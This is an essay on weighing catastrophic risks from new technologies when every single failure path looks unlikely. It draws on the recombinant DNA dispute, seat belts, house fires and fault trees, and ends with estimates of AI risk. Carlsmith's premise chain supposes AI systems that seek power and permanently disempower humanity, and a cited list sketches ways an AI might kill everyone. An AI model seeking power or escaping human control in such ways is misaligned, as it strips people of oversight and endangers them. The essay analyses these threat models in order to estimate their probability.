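# Deciding about catastrophic risks from new technologies when no single failure scenario is likely

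## What is being demanded when someone asks for a specific scenario?

People who warn that a new technology could cause a catastrophe are often asked how exactly that would happen. They describe a failure path, meaning one sequence of events that ends in the catastrophe. The listener finds the path far-fetched and takes the warning much less seriously. This exchange has recurred in debates about recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. It raises the general question of whether a danger needs at least one probable failure path before anyone should act on it. Engineers, judges and philosophers have all faced versions of this question.

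The 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, or splicing genes from one organism into another, shows the whole exchange. Time's *Doomsday* reported the critics' scenario, in which an altered strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* escapes from a laboratory, multiplies, reaches human intestines and causes baffling diseases. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, a 1976 debate in The Harvard Crimson, a Harvard biologist who wanted the work moved out of crowded cities complained that worried people were constantly told "you're just having bad dreams." A few months later Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard Medical School, gave them a more careful answer in a lecture, published in The Harvard Crimson as *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*. He divided the scenario into steps. An experiment would have to produce a dangerous organism, the organism would have to infect a laboratory worker,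 and the infection would then have to spread. Davis argued that even for a strain already carrying the gene for a potent toxin, a serious laboratory infection required "the compounding of four low probabilities", and that an epidemic was much less likely still.

Both speakers cited the 423 infections recorded over 25 years at the US Army's germ laboratories at Fort Detrick, but they disagreed about which catastrophe the record was evidence for. The critic took it to show that careful containment fails. Davis pointed out that none of the infections had spread to anyone outside the laboratory.

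People make a similar demand about AI. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, a professor writing in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* asked "how exactly might AI kill us all?" and listed five scenarios. The professor objected to the one in which a machine turns the planet into paperclips on the grounds that the factories would need planning permission. Another entry on the list was the reply that no human could foresee the methods of a much greater intelligence, which the professor called an "annoying catch-22 paradox" and ranked the vaguest and least probable of the five. Someone who warns about AI can therefore be faulted for the details of a specific scenario or for being vague without one.

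People sometimes ask the question sincerely, though, rather than as a debating trick. Steinberg mostly mocks the answers he gets in his Chicago Sun-Times column, *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* But in The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer who had lived through decades of doomsday predictions and started out sceptical asked for a plausible path and found some of the answers plausible enough to be frightening.

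### Three demands in one question

"How exactly?" can express at least three demands, and they differ a great deal in how hard they are to meet.

A demand for a possible path can be met with one coherent example of how the catastrophe could happen, provided the example does not contradict anything already known. A demand for a likely path requires a single scenario that is probable on its own. A demand for the actual path requires a prediction of how the catastrophe will happen.

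Some notation helps distinguish the three demands. Call the failure paths $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$. Someone asked for a possible path must describe one $A_i$ that could occur. Someone asked for a likely path must describe an $A_i$ whose probability, $P(A_i)$, exceeds some level, which the person asking rarely states. Someone asked for the actual path must identify in advance the $A_i$ that will occur. None of these is a demand for the aggregate risk, which a decision usually requires and which is the probability that at least one path occurs, including any that nobody has thought to list.

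A house fire shows how much these demands differ. Suppose a householder buys a smoke alarm and a neighbour asks how the house is going to burn down. The demand for a possible path is easy to meet, since someone could leave a pan of oil on the stove. According to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics*, cooking started 46.7% of an estimated 343,000 fires in American residential buildings in 2024. Heating accounted for 7.9% and electrical malfunction for 7.7%.

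The demand for a likely path, however, can't be met for a house fire. Gettysburg Connection (2025), a local news site, reports from census figures that 39.7 million Americans lived alone in 2025 and made up 29% of all households. That implies about 137 million households, and so roughly one reported fire a year for every 400 of them. For an average household, the chance of a cooking fire in a given year is about 1 in 850, and the chance of an electrical fire is about 1 in 5,000. These figures are rough, since a single fire can damage several homes and many small fires go unreported. Even among homes that do burn, no single cause on the list accounts for half of the fires, and "cooking" covers many different accidents with pans, ovens and toasters.

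As for the actual path, the householder has no idea, and neither does anyone else. The alarm is still a sensible thing to own.

The three demands cause trouble mainly when someone switches between them. A listener asks for a possible path, gets one, and then objects that it is improbable, as if they had asked for a likely one. Davis partly did this in his reply to the *E. coli* scenario. His four low probabilities, if correct, showed that one path was very unlikely. They would show that the overall danger was small only if the other paths were no more likely and there were not too many of them.

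### Risk, uncertainty and degrees of belief

House fires are an easy case because so many have already happened. Nobody could have predicted which houses would have electrical fires from 2014 to 2023, but the yearly total stayed between 23,400 and 26,100, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)*.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, through calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". An insurer can pool a hundred thousand kitchens and treat next year's claims almost as a fixed cost, but there is no comparable pool of first encounters with a new technology.

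People can still assign probabilities to unique events. Knight himself observed that a person facing a single case puts an opinion into the form of a probability, so many successes in so many trials, and then "feels" toward it as toward any other probability. Such a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. Bets are one way to measure it. If the most a person would pay for a ticket is ten cents, and the ticket is worth one dollar if the event occurs, that person's degree of belief is about 0.1. People can form degrees of belief without an accident record, but two well-informed people can hold very different numbers and have no past cases to check them against.

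An expert's precise figure doesn't turn uncertainty into risk either. Experts have been wrong before, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that a rational decision-maker should allow for the possibility that they will be wrong again. For a layperson, the chance that the experts are wrong may be most of the danger.

Probabilities of either kind feed into decisions through expected value. To compute it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

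$$EV = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

Suppose a fire would cost a household 40,000 dollars and has a 1 in 400 chance of happening this year. The expected loss is 100 dollars, so a device that halves the chance is worth up to 50 dollars a year to an owner who cares only about the average loss. By the same calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of ten thousand deaths, so an improbable event is not necessarily negligible.

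The usual reason for going by averages is that gains and losses cancel over many decisions. Knight thought an intelligent person would hardly ever treat a single case as completely isolated, but he made an exception for a decision that stakes one's whole fortune or one's life. A decision that risks catastrophe for a whole society seems to fall under the same exception, since there may be no later decisions to make up the loss.

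### What a new technology adds

Knight's uncertainty concerns missing probabilities. With a new technology more than that may be missing. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the models that describe how the main forces in the system relate to each other
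- the probabilities to attach to the key variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

The "cannot agree" matters as much as the "do not know", because a joint decision can be deeply uncertain even when each party is quite confident in its own model. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi list "severe", "radical", "fundamental" and "great" uncertainty among the other names for much the same condition. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers "great uncertainty", which in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) includes cases where people do not know what their options are, what consequences could follow, or whether they can rely on the experts.

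Hansson concluded that risk analysis had little to offer on nanotechnology. Risk analysts had built their tools for well-defined dangers of well-known technologies, such as the accidental explosion of a bomb. Critics of nanotechnology worried about self-replicating systems that might replace the human race, and nobody knew whether such systems could exist or what they would look like. He added that the promised benefits were just as uncertain, although enthusiasts tended to notice the uncertainty only in the critics' predictions.

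A new technology most obviously lacks an accident record. In safety guidelines quoted by the critic in The Harvard Crimson, the US National Institutes of Health conceded that the hazards of recombinant DNA could for the moment be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on". Fredrickson, who had directed the Institutes during the dispute, recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the analysis of benefits and hazards was locked in "concentric circles of ignorance".

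People also disagreed about which science applied. Davis's main complaint was that participants in the debate tacitly assumed any new organism might well survive and spread. He thought epidemiology and evolutionary theory made this very doubtful, because natural selection eliminates most novel strains. Two people who disagree about that assumption will assign very different probabilities to the same *E. coli* scenario, and adding detail to the scenario will not settle their disagreement.

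Davis expected accumulated experience to be the most reliable guide in the end. That is good advice when early accidents are small and treatable, but much worse when the first accident could do harm that nobody can undo. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) points out that no safe experiment can definitively settle whether an AI system would kill everyone, and that people often dismiss the concern for that reason. Munthe, a Swedish philosopher who works on precaution, describes the general predicament as knowing that new technologies may do serious harm, but not whether they will or exactly what the harm would be.

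### The case for the demand

If a claim names no mechanism, nobody can check it. The critics of recombinant DNA had named an organism and a route, so scientists could investigate both. Davis cited English tests in which people received doses of the laboratory strain of *E. coli* far larger than an accident would deliver, and the bacteria disappeared from their stools within days. A warning about "unforeseeable disasters" could not have prompted that experiment. People can also invent dangers without limit. Hansson calls an argument that rests only on what *can* happen a mere possibility argument, and he notes that one can be made against almost any action, since almost any action might start a social conflict that ends in war. One can also be made against doing nothing, so such arguments cannot help anyone choose.

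Hansson accepted that bare possibilities sometimes count. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop, even with no evidence that it is, because he loses nothing by stopping. But the bare possibility that drug-carrying nanodevices will prove toxic after many years is a weak reason to abandon them, because they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

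He proposed two tests to sort these cases. The first is whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible and important, as with the cures. The second is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. He thought the fear of a "nano divide" between rich and poor fails the second test, because any useful new technology could produce such a divide.

Applying either test requires some account of how the technology leads to the harm, but not a probability for it. So this case seems to support asking for a possible path, and for some reason to connect that path to this technology in particular, much more than it supports asking for a likely path.

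### The case against it

An outcome can be probable even when every route to it is improbable, because the chances of separate routes add up. A town of 40,000 average American households should expect about a hundred reported fires this year. A sceptic could go from door to door and correctly dismiss each proposed fire, from this stove or that heater, as very unlikely, but would be badly wrong to conclude that the town will have no fires. Someone who rejects a warning because each scenario is far-fetched makes the same mistake. Demanding the path that events will actually take is even less reasonable. Lempert and colleagues hold that any one story about the long-term future, or any small number of them, "is bound to be wrong", and this applies equally to stories in which everything goes well.

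The argument shows that the aggregate risk *can* be high. Whether it *is* high depends on how many paths there are, how probable each one is, and whether they all depend on the same doubtful condition, as most of the AI scenarios in CNA's list depend on a machine more capable than humans. Davis was multiplying small probabilities along one path, which quickly lowers the estimated danger. A critic with a dozen other organisms and routes in mind would have added probabilities across paths, which raises it. Estimating the danger in 1977 required both operations, but the *E. coli* scenario alone provided only enough information for the multiplication.

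## Why does a seat belt make sense if no one can say which crash is coming?

Drivers fasten their seat belts without knowing which crash they might have. It could be a skid on ice or a collision with a van that runs a red light, and on any given trip there will almost certainly be no crash. Yet nobody thinks drivers should have to name a probable crash before buckling up. The seat belt is therefore an obvious reply to the demand for a likely path to catastrophe. The strength of this reply depends on the numbers and on how similar the situation is with a new technology.

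### From one trip to a lifetime

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked and had seen years of advertising about them. In 1978 the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. They estimated that for one person making one trip, the chance of a fatal accident was about one in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury, one lasting beyond the day of the accident, was about one in 100,000. At those odds, a driver who doesn't wear a belt on a given trip will almost certainly avoid serious harm.

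The average American, however, made about 800 car trips a year, which comes to 40,000 over fifty years of driving. The easiest way to find the risk over all those trips is to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. Let $p$ be the chance of an accident on one trip. The chance of completing that trip safely is $1-p$. If the trips are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds on the next, then the chance of completing two safely is $(1-p)^2$, and the chance of completing $n$ safely is $(1-p)^n$. In every other case at least one accident happens, so:

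$$P(\text{at least one accident in } n \text{ trips}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For a disabling injury, $p$ is 1/100,000 and $n$ is 40,000:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000} \approx 0.33$$

For a fatal accident, $p$ is 1/3,500,000:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{3{,}500{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000} \approx 0.011$$

So a risk that looks negligible on each trip becomes a one-in-three chance of a disabling injury over a lifetime, and roughly a one-in-ninety chance of death. Multiplying $n$ by $p$ gives 0.4 for injuries, which overstates the chance of injury because it is the average number of disabling injuries per driving lifetime, and some people have more than one. For deaths, $np$ is so small that it is a good approximation of the probability.

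Slovic and colleagues stated their main assumption, which was that accidents strike at random and independently. Real drivers differ, though, and the same driver makes all 40,000 trips. Suppose half of all drivers have a fifth of the average injury rate and the other half have nine fifths of it. The cautious half then face a lifetime chance of about 8% and the others about 51%. The average over everyone is about 30%, not far from the original 33%, but that average describes neither group. (Dependence does much more damage when separate failure paths share a cause.)

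Driving has also become safer. The death rate was 3.31 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1976. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, with 36,640 deaths. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. If the risk per trip has fallen in the same proportion as the rate per mile did between 1976 and 2025, the chance of dying over 40,000 trips is now about 1 in 260. This is a rough figure because trips may have changed in length and the official rate includes pedestrians and cyclists, whom the 1978 estimate left out.

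### Why the single trip feels safe enough

Anyone who accepts the odds for one trip can calculate the lifetime figure from them, so it adds no new information. It should not change the choice of someone who decides strictly by expected value, because the nuisance of buckling up also recurs 40,000 times.

NHTSA says that a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of fatal injury in a passenger car by 45%. Applied to the 1978 odds, when few people wore belts, that lowers the lifetime chance of dying in a crash by about half a percentage point, or 1 in 200. If buckling up takes five seconds, doing it for 40,000 trips takes about 56 hours. By this rough calculation, saving one life takes around 11,000 hours of buckling, or fifteen months. That is worthwhile for anyone who expects to live for decades, even before counting the injuries avoided, and the ratio of time spent to risk avoided is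 the same for a single trip.

People don't seem to reason this way. Slovic and colleagues argued that people can only worry about so much, so they ignore the threats whose probabilities look closest to zero, such as falling elevators and exploding televisions. They supported this with an earlier experiment in which people played a farm management game and could insure against five natural hazards. Every hazard had the same expected loss, about 495 dollars, and every policy cost 500 dollars. Among the players, 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing 1,980 dollars. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing 247,500 dollars, although they would have lost the farm. Standard economic theories of insurance predict the opposite, because the larger loss is the one a person can't absorb.

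Experience makes drivers less likely to wear a seat belt, because on each safe trip the belt takes a little effort, causes a little discomfort and brings no visible benefit.

The psychologists then tested whether showing people the risk over a lifetime of driving would make them more willing to wear belts. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a University of Oregon newspaper and divided them at random into two groups. One group read the odds of death and injury for a single trip, and the other read the odds for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 4 of the 41 people, about 10%, thought the information would change their belt use. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear belts more. A law requiring belts or air bags had the support of 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group. When everyone later saw both presentations, 80% found the lifetime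 argument for belts more convincing.

The two groups were given different advice as well as different numbers. The single-trip group read that belts were "just not necessary" and that any effort was unlikely to bring any benefit, while the lifetime group read that belts were "quite important". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the longer view from the effect of the advice, and some participants may simply have agreed with what they had just read. It also measured what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that good intentions would last through thousands of uneventful trips. They thought that strictly enforced laws or air bags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

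Later evidence from real driving suggests that some people decide trip by trip whether to wear a belt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs* describes a study, led by Ian Reagan of NHTSA, that followed 100 cars for a year and covered more than 100,000 trips. Drivers who wore belts only some of the time buckled up on more than 80% of their high-speed interstate trips but on only about half of their trips on slower roads. In effect, they were guessing which trips would need a belt. According to NHTSA, most fatal crashes happen within 25 miles of home and at less than 40 mph. That may only reflect where people do most of their driving, but it means that drivers who buckle up only on interstates will be unbelted in many fatal crashes.

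### What the total frequency can justify

Public safety officials have an easier problem than drivers because they deal with everyone's trips at once. The 1978 estimates were based on an assumed total of about 163 billion person trips a year. At one death per 3.5 million trips, that is about 47,000 deaths a year. An official can be nearly certain that wider belt use will save many lives without being able to predict where any one crash will occur.

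This works because a belt is a general safeguard, a measure that reduces harm across many failure paths. Suppose a trip can end in any of several kinds of fatal crash, with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, and a belt prevents a fraction $e_i$ of the deaths in crashes of kind $i$. The belt then lowers the chance of death on that trip by

$$p_1e_1 + p_2e_2 + \dots + p_ne_n$$

If the belt works equally well in every kind of crash, each $e_i$ equals the same number $e$, and the sum becomes $e(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)$. Only the total then matters, so nobody needs to know how it divides between skids and head-on collisions, or even to have a complete list of the ways cars crash.

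Seat belts help in very different kinds of crashes, though not equally well in all of them. *The Effectiveness of Belt Systems in Frontal and Rollover Crashes* (1977) found that in frontal crashes a lap and shoulder belt reduced severe injuries to every region of the body. In rollovers, belts helped mainly by keeping people from being thrown out of the car. In practice, the average benefit over all crashes is enough to justify wearing one. Kahane, who evaluated safety technologies at NHTSA, reported that the effectiveness of belts had stayed quite stable over the years.

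Finding that average takes care, even with thousands of deaths a year to study. NHTSA reports that 22,713 occupants of passenger vehicles died in 2024 and that 48% of those whose belt use was known were unbelted. National belt use was 91.3% in 2025. Taken at face value, the two percentages imply that unbelted people were nearly ten times as likely to die. But belts cut the risk by 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks, which accounts for a factor of only about two. Most of the gap presumably comes from other differences, such as unbelted people driving faster or crashing more often. In the 100-car study, drivers who seldom wore belts had nearly twice the rate of at-fault crashes and near-crashes, although that difference was not statistically significant.

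The benefit is also statistical. NHTSA estimates that seat belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017, but nobody could list the people saved. The estimate is the difference between the number of people who died and the number who would have died without belts.

A seat belt, like a smoke alarm, is worth having even though nobody can say which accident will happen. It would likewise be a mistake to do nothing about a new technology just because no single path to catastrophe is likely.

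### Why engineers still crash cars in particular ways

The total frequency of crashes can show that a car needs a belt, but not where an engineer should reinforce the door frame. If the known cases are typical, roughly 11,800 of the occupants who died in 2024 were wearing their belts. To save people like them, engineers have to study how belted people die in each kind of crash.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a "small overlap" frontal crash test. The driver's-side quarter of the car's front end strikes a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph, with a dummy the size of an average man belted into the driver's seat (Claims Journal, 2012). The test imitates a car whose front corner clips an oncoming vehicle or a pole. The impact largely misses the structures that absorb a head-on collision, so the force goes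 into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet.

The institute began with eleven luxury and near-luxury midsize cars from the 2012 model year. Two of them, the Acura TL and the Volvo S60, earned a good rating, and the Infiniti G was acceptable. Four were marginal, and the other four, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, were poor.

These expensive cars did poorly despite earlier frontal testing. In a statement carried by InvestorPlace's *Luxury Cars Don’t Score So Hot on New Frontal Crash Test*, the institute's president said that nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal tests, yet frontal crashes still killed more than 10,000 people a year. The older tests had left out small overlap crashes, which according to Insurance Journal (2012) made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in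 a front seat. The institute later added a passenger-side version of the small overlap test, because a car that protects the driver's corner well may not protect the passenger's.

Looking at a specific scenario can also reveal that a safeguard is dangerous in some circumstances. NHTSA warns that an air bag can seriously injure or kill an occupant who isn't wearing a belt. In the formula above, $e_i$ would be negative for that kind of crash, which wouldn't be visible in an average over all crashes.

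The institute's engineers needed to know how a small overlap crash could happen, in enough detail to reproduce it with a barrier and a dummy, and they needed some evidence that it mattered. They didn't have to claim that a particular motorist would probably have one. They used the scenario to improve the protection, whereas people arguing about new technologies often demand a scenario before they will accept any protection at all.

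### What a new technology may lack

The biggest difference between driving and a technology that has never caused a catastrophe is that driving has an accident record. The figure of 36,640 comes from that record, not from listing every way to crash and adding up the probabilities. There is no comparable total for the technology, so the seat belt comparison gives no reason to think its aggregate risk is high.

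A clean record doesn't prove that a technology is safe. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of thirty years without one is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%, so thirty quiet years would be unsurprising even with a danger quite this large. Drivers face the same difficulty with their own records. At one disabling injury per 100,000 trips, about 90% of people will have had none after 10,000 trips, or more than twelve years of driving. Drivers also can't judge the risk of dying from their own records, because everyone still driving has survived every trip. But they can at least correct their impressions by looking at everyone else's trips.

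People may overestimate the dangers of a technology when they have no first-hand experience of it. Slovic and colleagues noted that many people greatly feared nuclear reactor accidents, although these were also unlikely. They attributed this fear to critics' belief that a catastrophe was likely. People had no personal experience of safe reactors and relied on news reports, which covered breakdowns more than normal operation. The motorist's complacency is therefore poor evidence that the public underestimates the dangers of an unfamiliar technology.

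The formula for repeated trips may not apply either. A steady 1% yearly risk would mean about a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years, but a technology's yearly risk might fall as people learn, or rise as the technology spreads. And if most of the danger lies in one irreversible step, such as the first release of an organism, then $n$ is 1 and the formula returns $p$. In that case, any adding up has to be done across the different ways that step could go wrong, rather than over years.

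Wearing a seat belt takes so little effort that the estimate of risk can be badly wrong without changing the decision. If the lifetime risk of death were ten times smaller than the 1978 figure, people would spend about twelve years buckling up for each life saved, instead of fifteen months, and the belt would still be worth wearing for a young driver. An error of the same size could reverse a decision to give up a whole line of research, because the benefits lost could be very large. Even on the roads, a good estimate of the total harm doesn't always lead to quick action. NHTSA's own analysis found that requiring automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that the agency nevertheless gave manufacturers two more years to comply in November 2026.

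The seat belt analogy is most useful for precautions that are cheap and would help in many different accidents. The Harvard biologist who wanted recombinant DNA work moved out of crowded cities was asking for such a precaution. Distance would have given some protection against many organisms and many kinds of leak, though less against a germ that an infected worker could carry onto a train. Whether the move was worth the disruption depended on the total risk from all the possible leaks. Nobody could count those leaks, so anyone who wanted a figure for the total would have had to estimate the risk from each path and combine the estimates.

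## How do many unlikely failure paths add up?

The probability of a catastrophe depends on both how likely each failure path is and how often the paths happen together.

Take two paths, $A$ and $B$. Adding their probabilities counts the cases in which both occur twice, so the correct total subtracts those cases once:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

If the two paths can never occur together, the last term is zero and the total is the plain sum. If $B$ happens only when $A$ does, the last term cancels $P(B)$ and the total is just $P(A)$. All other cases fall in between, and the same limits hold for any number of paths:

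$$\max_i P(A_i) \;\le\; P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \;\le\; P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_n)$$

The aggregate risk can't be smaller than the probability of the likeliest path, because that path alone is enough for a catastrophe. It can't be larger than the sum, because the sum counts every case at least once. (If the sum comes to more than 1, the upper limit is simply 1.)

These limits can be very far apart. Suppose there are 50 paths and each has a 2% chance of happening.

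- If the paths always occur together, the aggregate risk is 2%.
- If they are independent, it is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.
- If no two of them can occur together, it is 100%.

Suppose there are fifty failure paths, each with a 2% probability. A sceptic may note that no path exceeds 2%, while an alarmed critic may add all fifty and conclude that failure is certain. They are using the same figures but disagree about how much the paths overlap, often without having discussed it.

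### Fault trees and common causes

Engineers work out the overlap with a fault tree, a diagram with an accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 handbook became the leading guide to the method. The analyst asks what could directly cause the accident, then asks the same about each cause. Symbols called gates connect the levels. SafetyIQ's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Explained With Examples and How It Works* explains that an OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must occur.

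The limits above apply to separate failure paths because those paths meet at an OR gate. The steps along a single path meet at an AND gate, where independent probabilities multiply. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing to start in a power cut. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from contaminated fuel in a tank that the two generators share. Each still fails 1% of the time, but in 1 power cut out of 1,000 the contaminated fuel stops both. The chance of losing both generators rises to about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main reason to be suspicious of a tiny probability that someone got by multiplying several small ones.

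The shared tank has the opposite effect at an OR gate. The chance that at least one generator fails drops slightly, from 1.99% to 1.89%, because more of the failures coincide. So a common cause raises the total risk when it defeats several safeguards at once, and lowers it when it links several paths that would each be enough for a catastrophe. Knowing only that the risks are correlated, we can't tell whether the total is higher or lower than it would be if they were independent.

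*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety. The paper favours several layers of protection because no single safety technique is reliable enough. Engineers often picture such layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident normally happening only when the holes in all the slices line up. Extra layers help more when the techniques fail for different reasons.

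The totals from such calculations can be unwelcome. NASA recalls that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful mission. The result discouraged further quantitative analysis, and the agency relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### A condition that every path needs

The sceptic's best tool is to look for a shared prerequisite, a condition without which none of the paths can happen. If that condition has probability $q$, then

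$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \le q$$

however many paths there are. A critic can go on adding scenarios all day without raising the total above $q$.

Suppose the 50 paths all require a condition that has a 10% chance of being true and that, if it is true, each path independently has a 2% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one path occurs is then about 64% if the condition is true, so the aggregate risk is 10% of that, or about 6.4%.

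That calculation treats 2% as the chance of each path once the condition holds. If the 2% already includes the doubt about the condition, each path must have a 20% chance when the condition is true, since 10% of 20% is 2%. With fifty independent paths at 20% each, at least one is almost certain to occur if the condition holds, so the aggregate risk is almost 10%. A sceptic who multiplied 64% by 10% in this case would count the same doubt twice. It helps to ask whoever supplied the estimates whether they already include the doubt about the condition.

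Even so, 10% is far below the 64% that fifty independent paths at 2% would give. A prerequisite lowers the total much more than the mix of cautious and dangerous drivers did in the seat belt example, because every path has a probability of zero if the prerequisite isn't met.

In the recombinant DNA dispute, Davis's claim that natural selection eliminates most novel strains was an argument of this kind. It was much stronger than his four low probabilities, because almost any epidemic scenario needs an organism that can survive and spread outside the laboratory. Anyone who accepted it had a reason to lower their estimate of the risk from organisms nobody had yet described.

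The cap doesn't hold if even a few paths can occur without the condition. If 45 of the 50 paths need it and the other five each have a 2% chance whether or not it is met, the aggregate risk is about 15%, more than double the 6.4% and well above the supposed cap. So a sceptic has to show that the condition is necessary, not just that it appears in the usual scenarios.

A low $q$ is also only as reassuring as the evidence for it. If the prerequisite turns out to be met, the risk in the example jumps from 6.4% to 64%. Anyone who relies on a low $q$ should therefore want to know how people would find out that the prerequisite had been met, and whether they would still have time to act.

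### Long lists that prove little

A long list of failure paths may have a very small total probability. If fifty paths each have a probability of one in a million, the probability that at least one occurs is at most 1 in 20,000, however much the paths overlap. A critic who lists fifty paths without even a rough probability for any of them has therefore not shown that the total risk is high.

The list may also contain the same path many times. A machine that turns the planet into paperclips and one that turns it into staples are nearly the same risk. Suppose the 50 paths are really five different dangers, each with a 2% chance and each described in ten ways. If the five are independent, the total is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6%, instead of 64%.

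A more exact way to handle overlap is to go through the list in order and count only what each item adds:

$$P(A_1) + P(A_2 \text{ and not } A_1) + P(A_3 \text{ and neither } A_1 \text{ nor } A_2) + \dots$$

This sum always equals the aggregate risk, whether or not the paths are independent. When considering a new scenario, it is also useful to ask how likely it would be if none of the earlier ones happened. The staples scenario would then have a probability close to zero, because whatever prevented the paperclips would probably have prevented the staples too. An engineered virus released by terrorists might keep most of its probability, since preventing the paperclips would do little to stop it.

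### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Published arguments about AI show how much a risk estimate depends on the way its author divides up the future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one danger, that people will lose control of AI systems that seek power. It divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

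| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
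| Some systems in use seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He described all these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

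Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, but it in effect groups many failure paths by what they have in common. The premise about disempowerment doesn't specify whether the systems use weapons, hacking or money, so its 40% covers every method. Each premise is close to a prerequisite that all the paths share. A reader who thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build such systems by 2070 can therefore cap this danger at 10% without considering any of the methods.

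The cap is not quite exact, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if a premise were false. For example, people might build the systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith called his result a lower bound and said he would probably raise it by a percentage point or two to allow for such cases. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as those in which AI empowers the wrong people.

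### How multiplying can understate a risk

Long chains like Carlsmith's are open to an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts his example, in which the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would need to get through and given him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%.

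Yudkowsky objected that the later probabilities should have been higher. A candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth may be much better than even. If the chances at the six stages are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their product is about 13%, eight times the original figure. Trump did win the nomination, but one win can't show which number was right.

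Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid if each one is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier stages have happened. But people find it hard to imagine having learned this, and they are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. Someone who cautiously assigns 90% to each of ten stages ends up with 35%. If the true answer were 90%, the stages would have to average about 99%, which looks overconfident to most people. An author can make almost any event look unlikely by adding stages. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the method gives "systematically low answers" even when the probabilities are meant to be conditional.

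Carlsmith tried to guard against this objection by restating the argument with three premises instead of six, and also in a positive form in which things turn out well. The answer stayed at about 5%, but this is only weakly reassuring, because he had deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that using fewer premises, such as by guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things would have to happen, and some events do require many.

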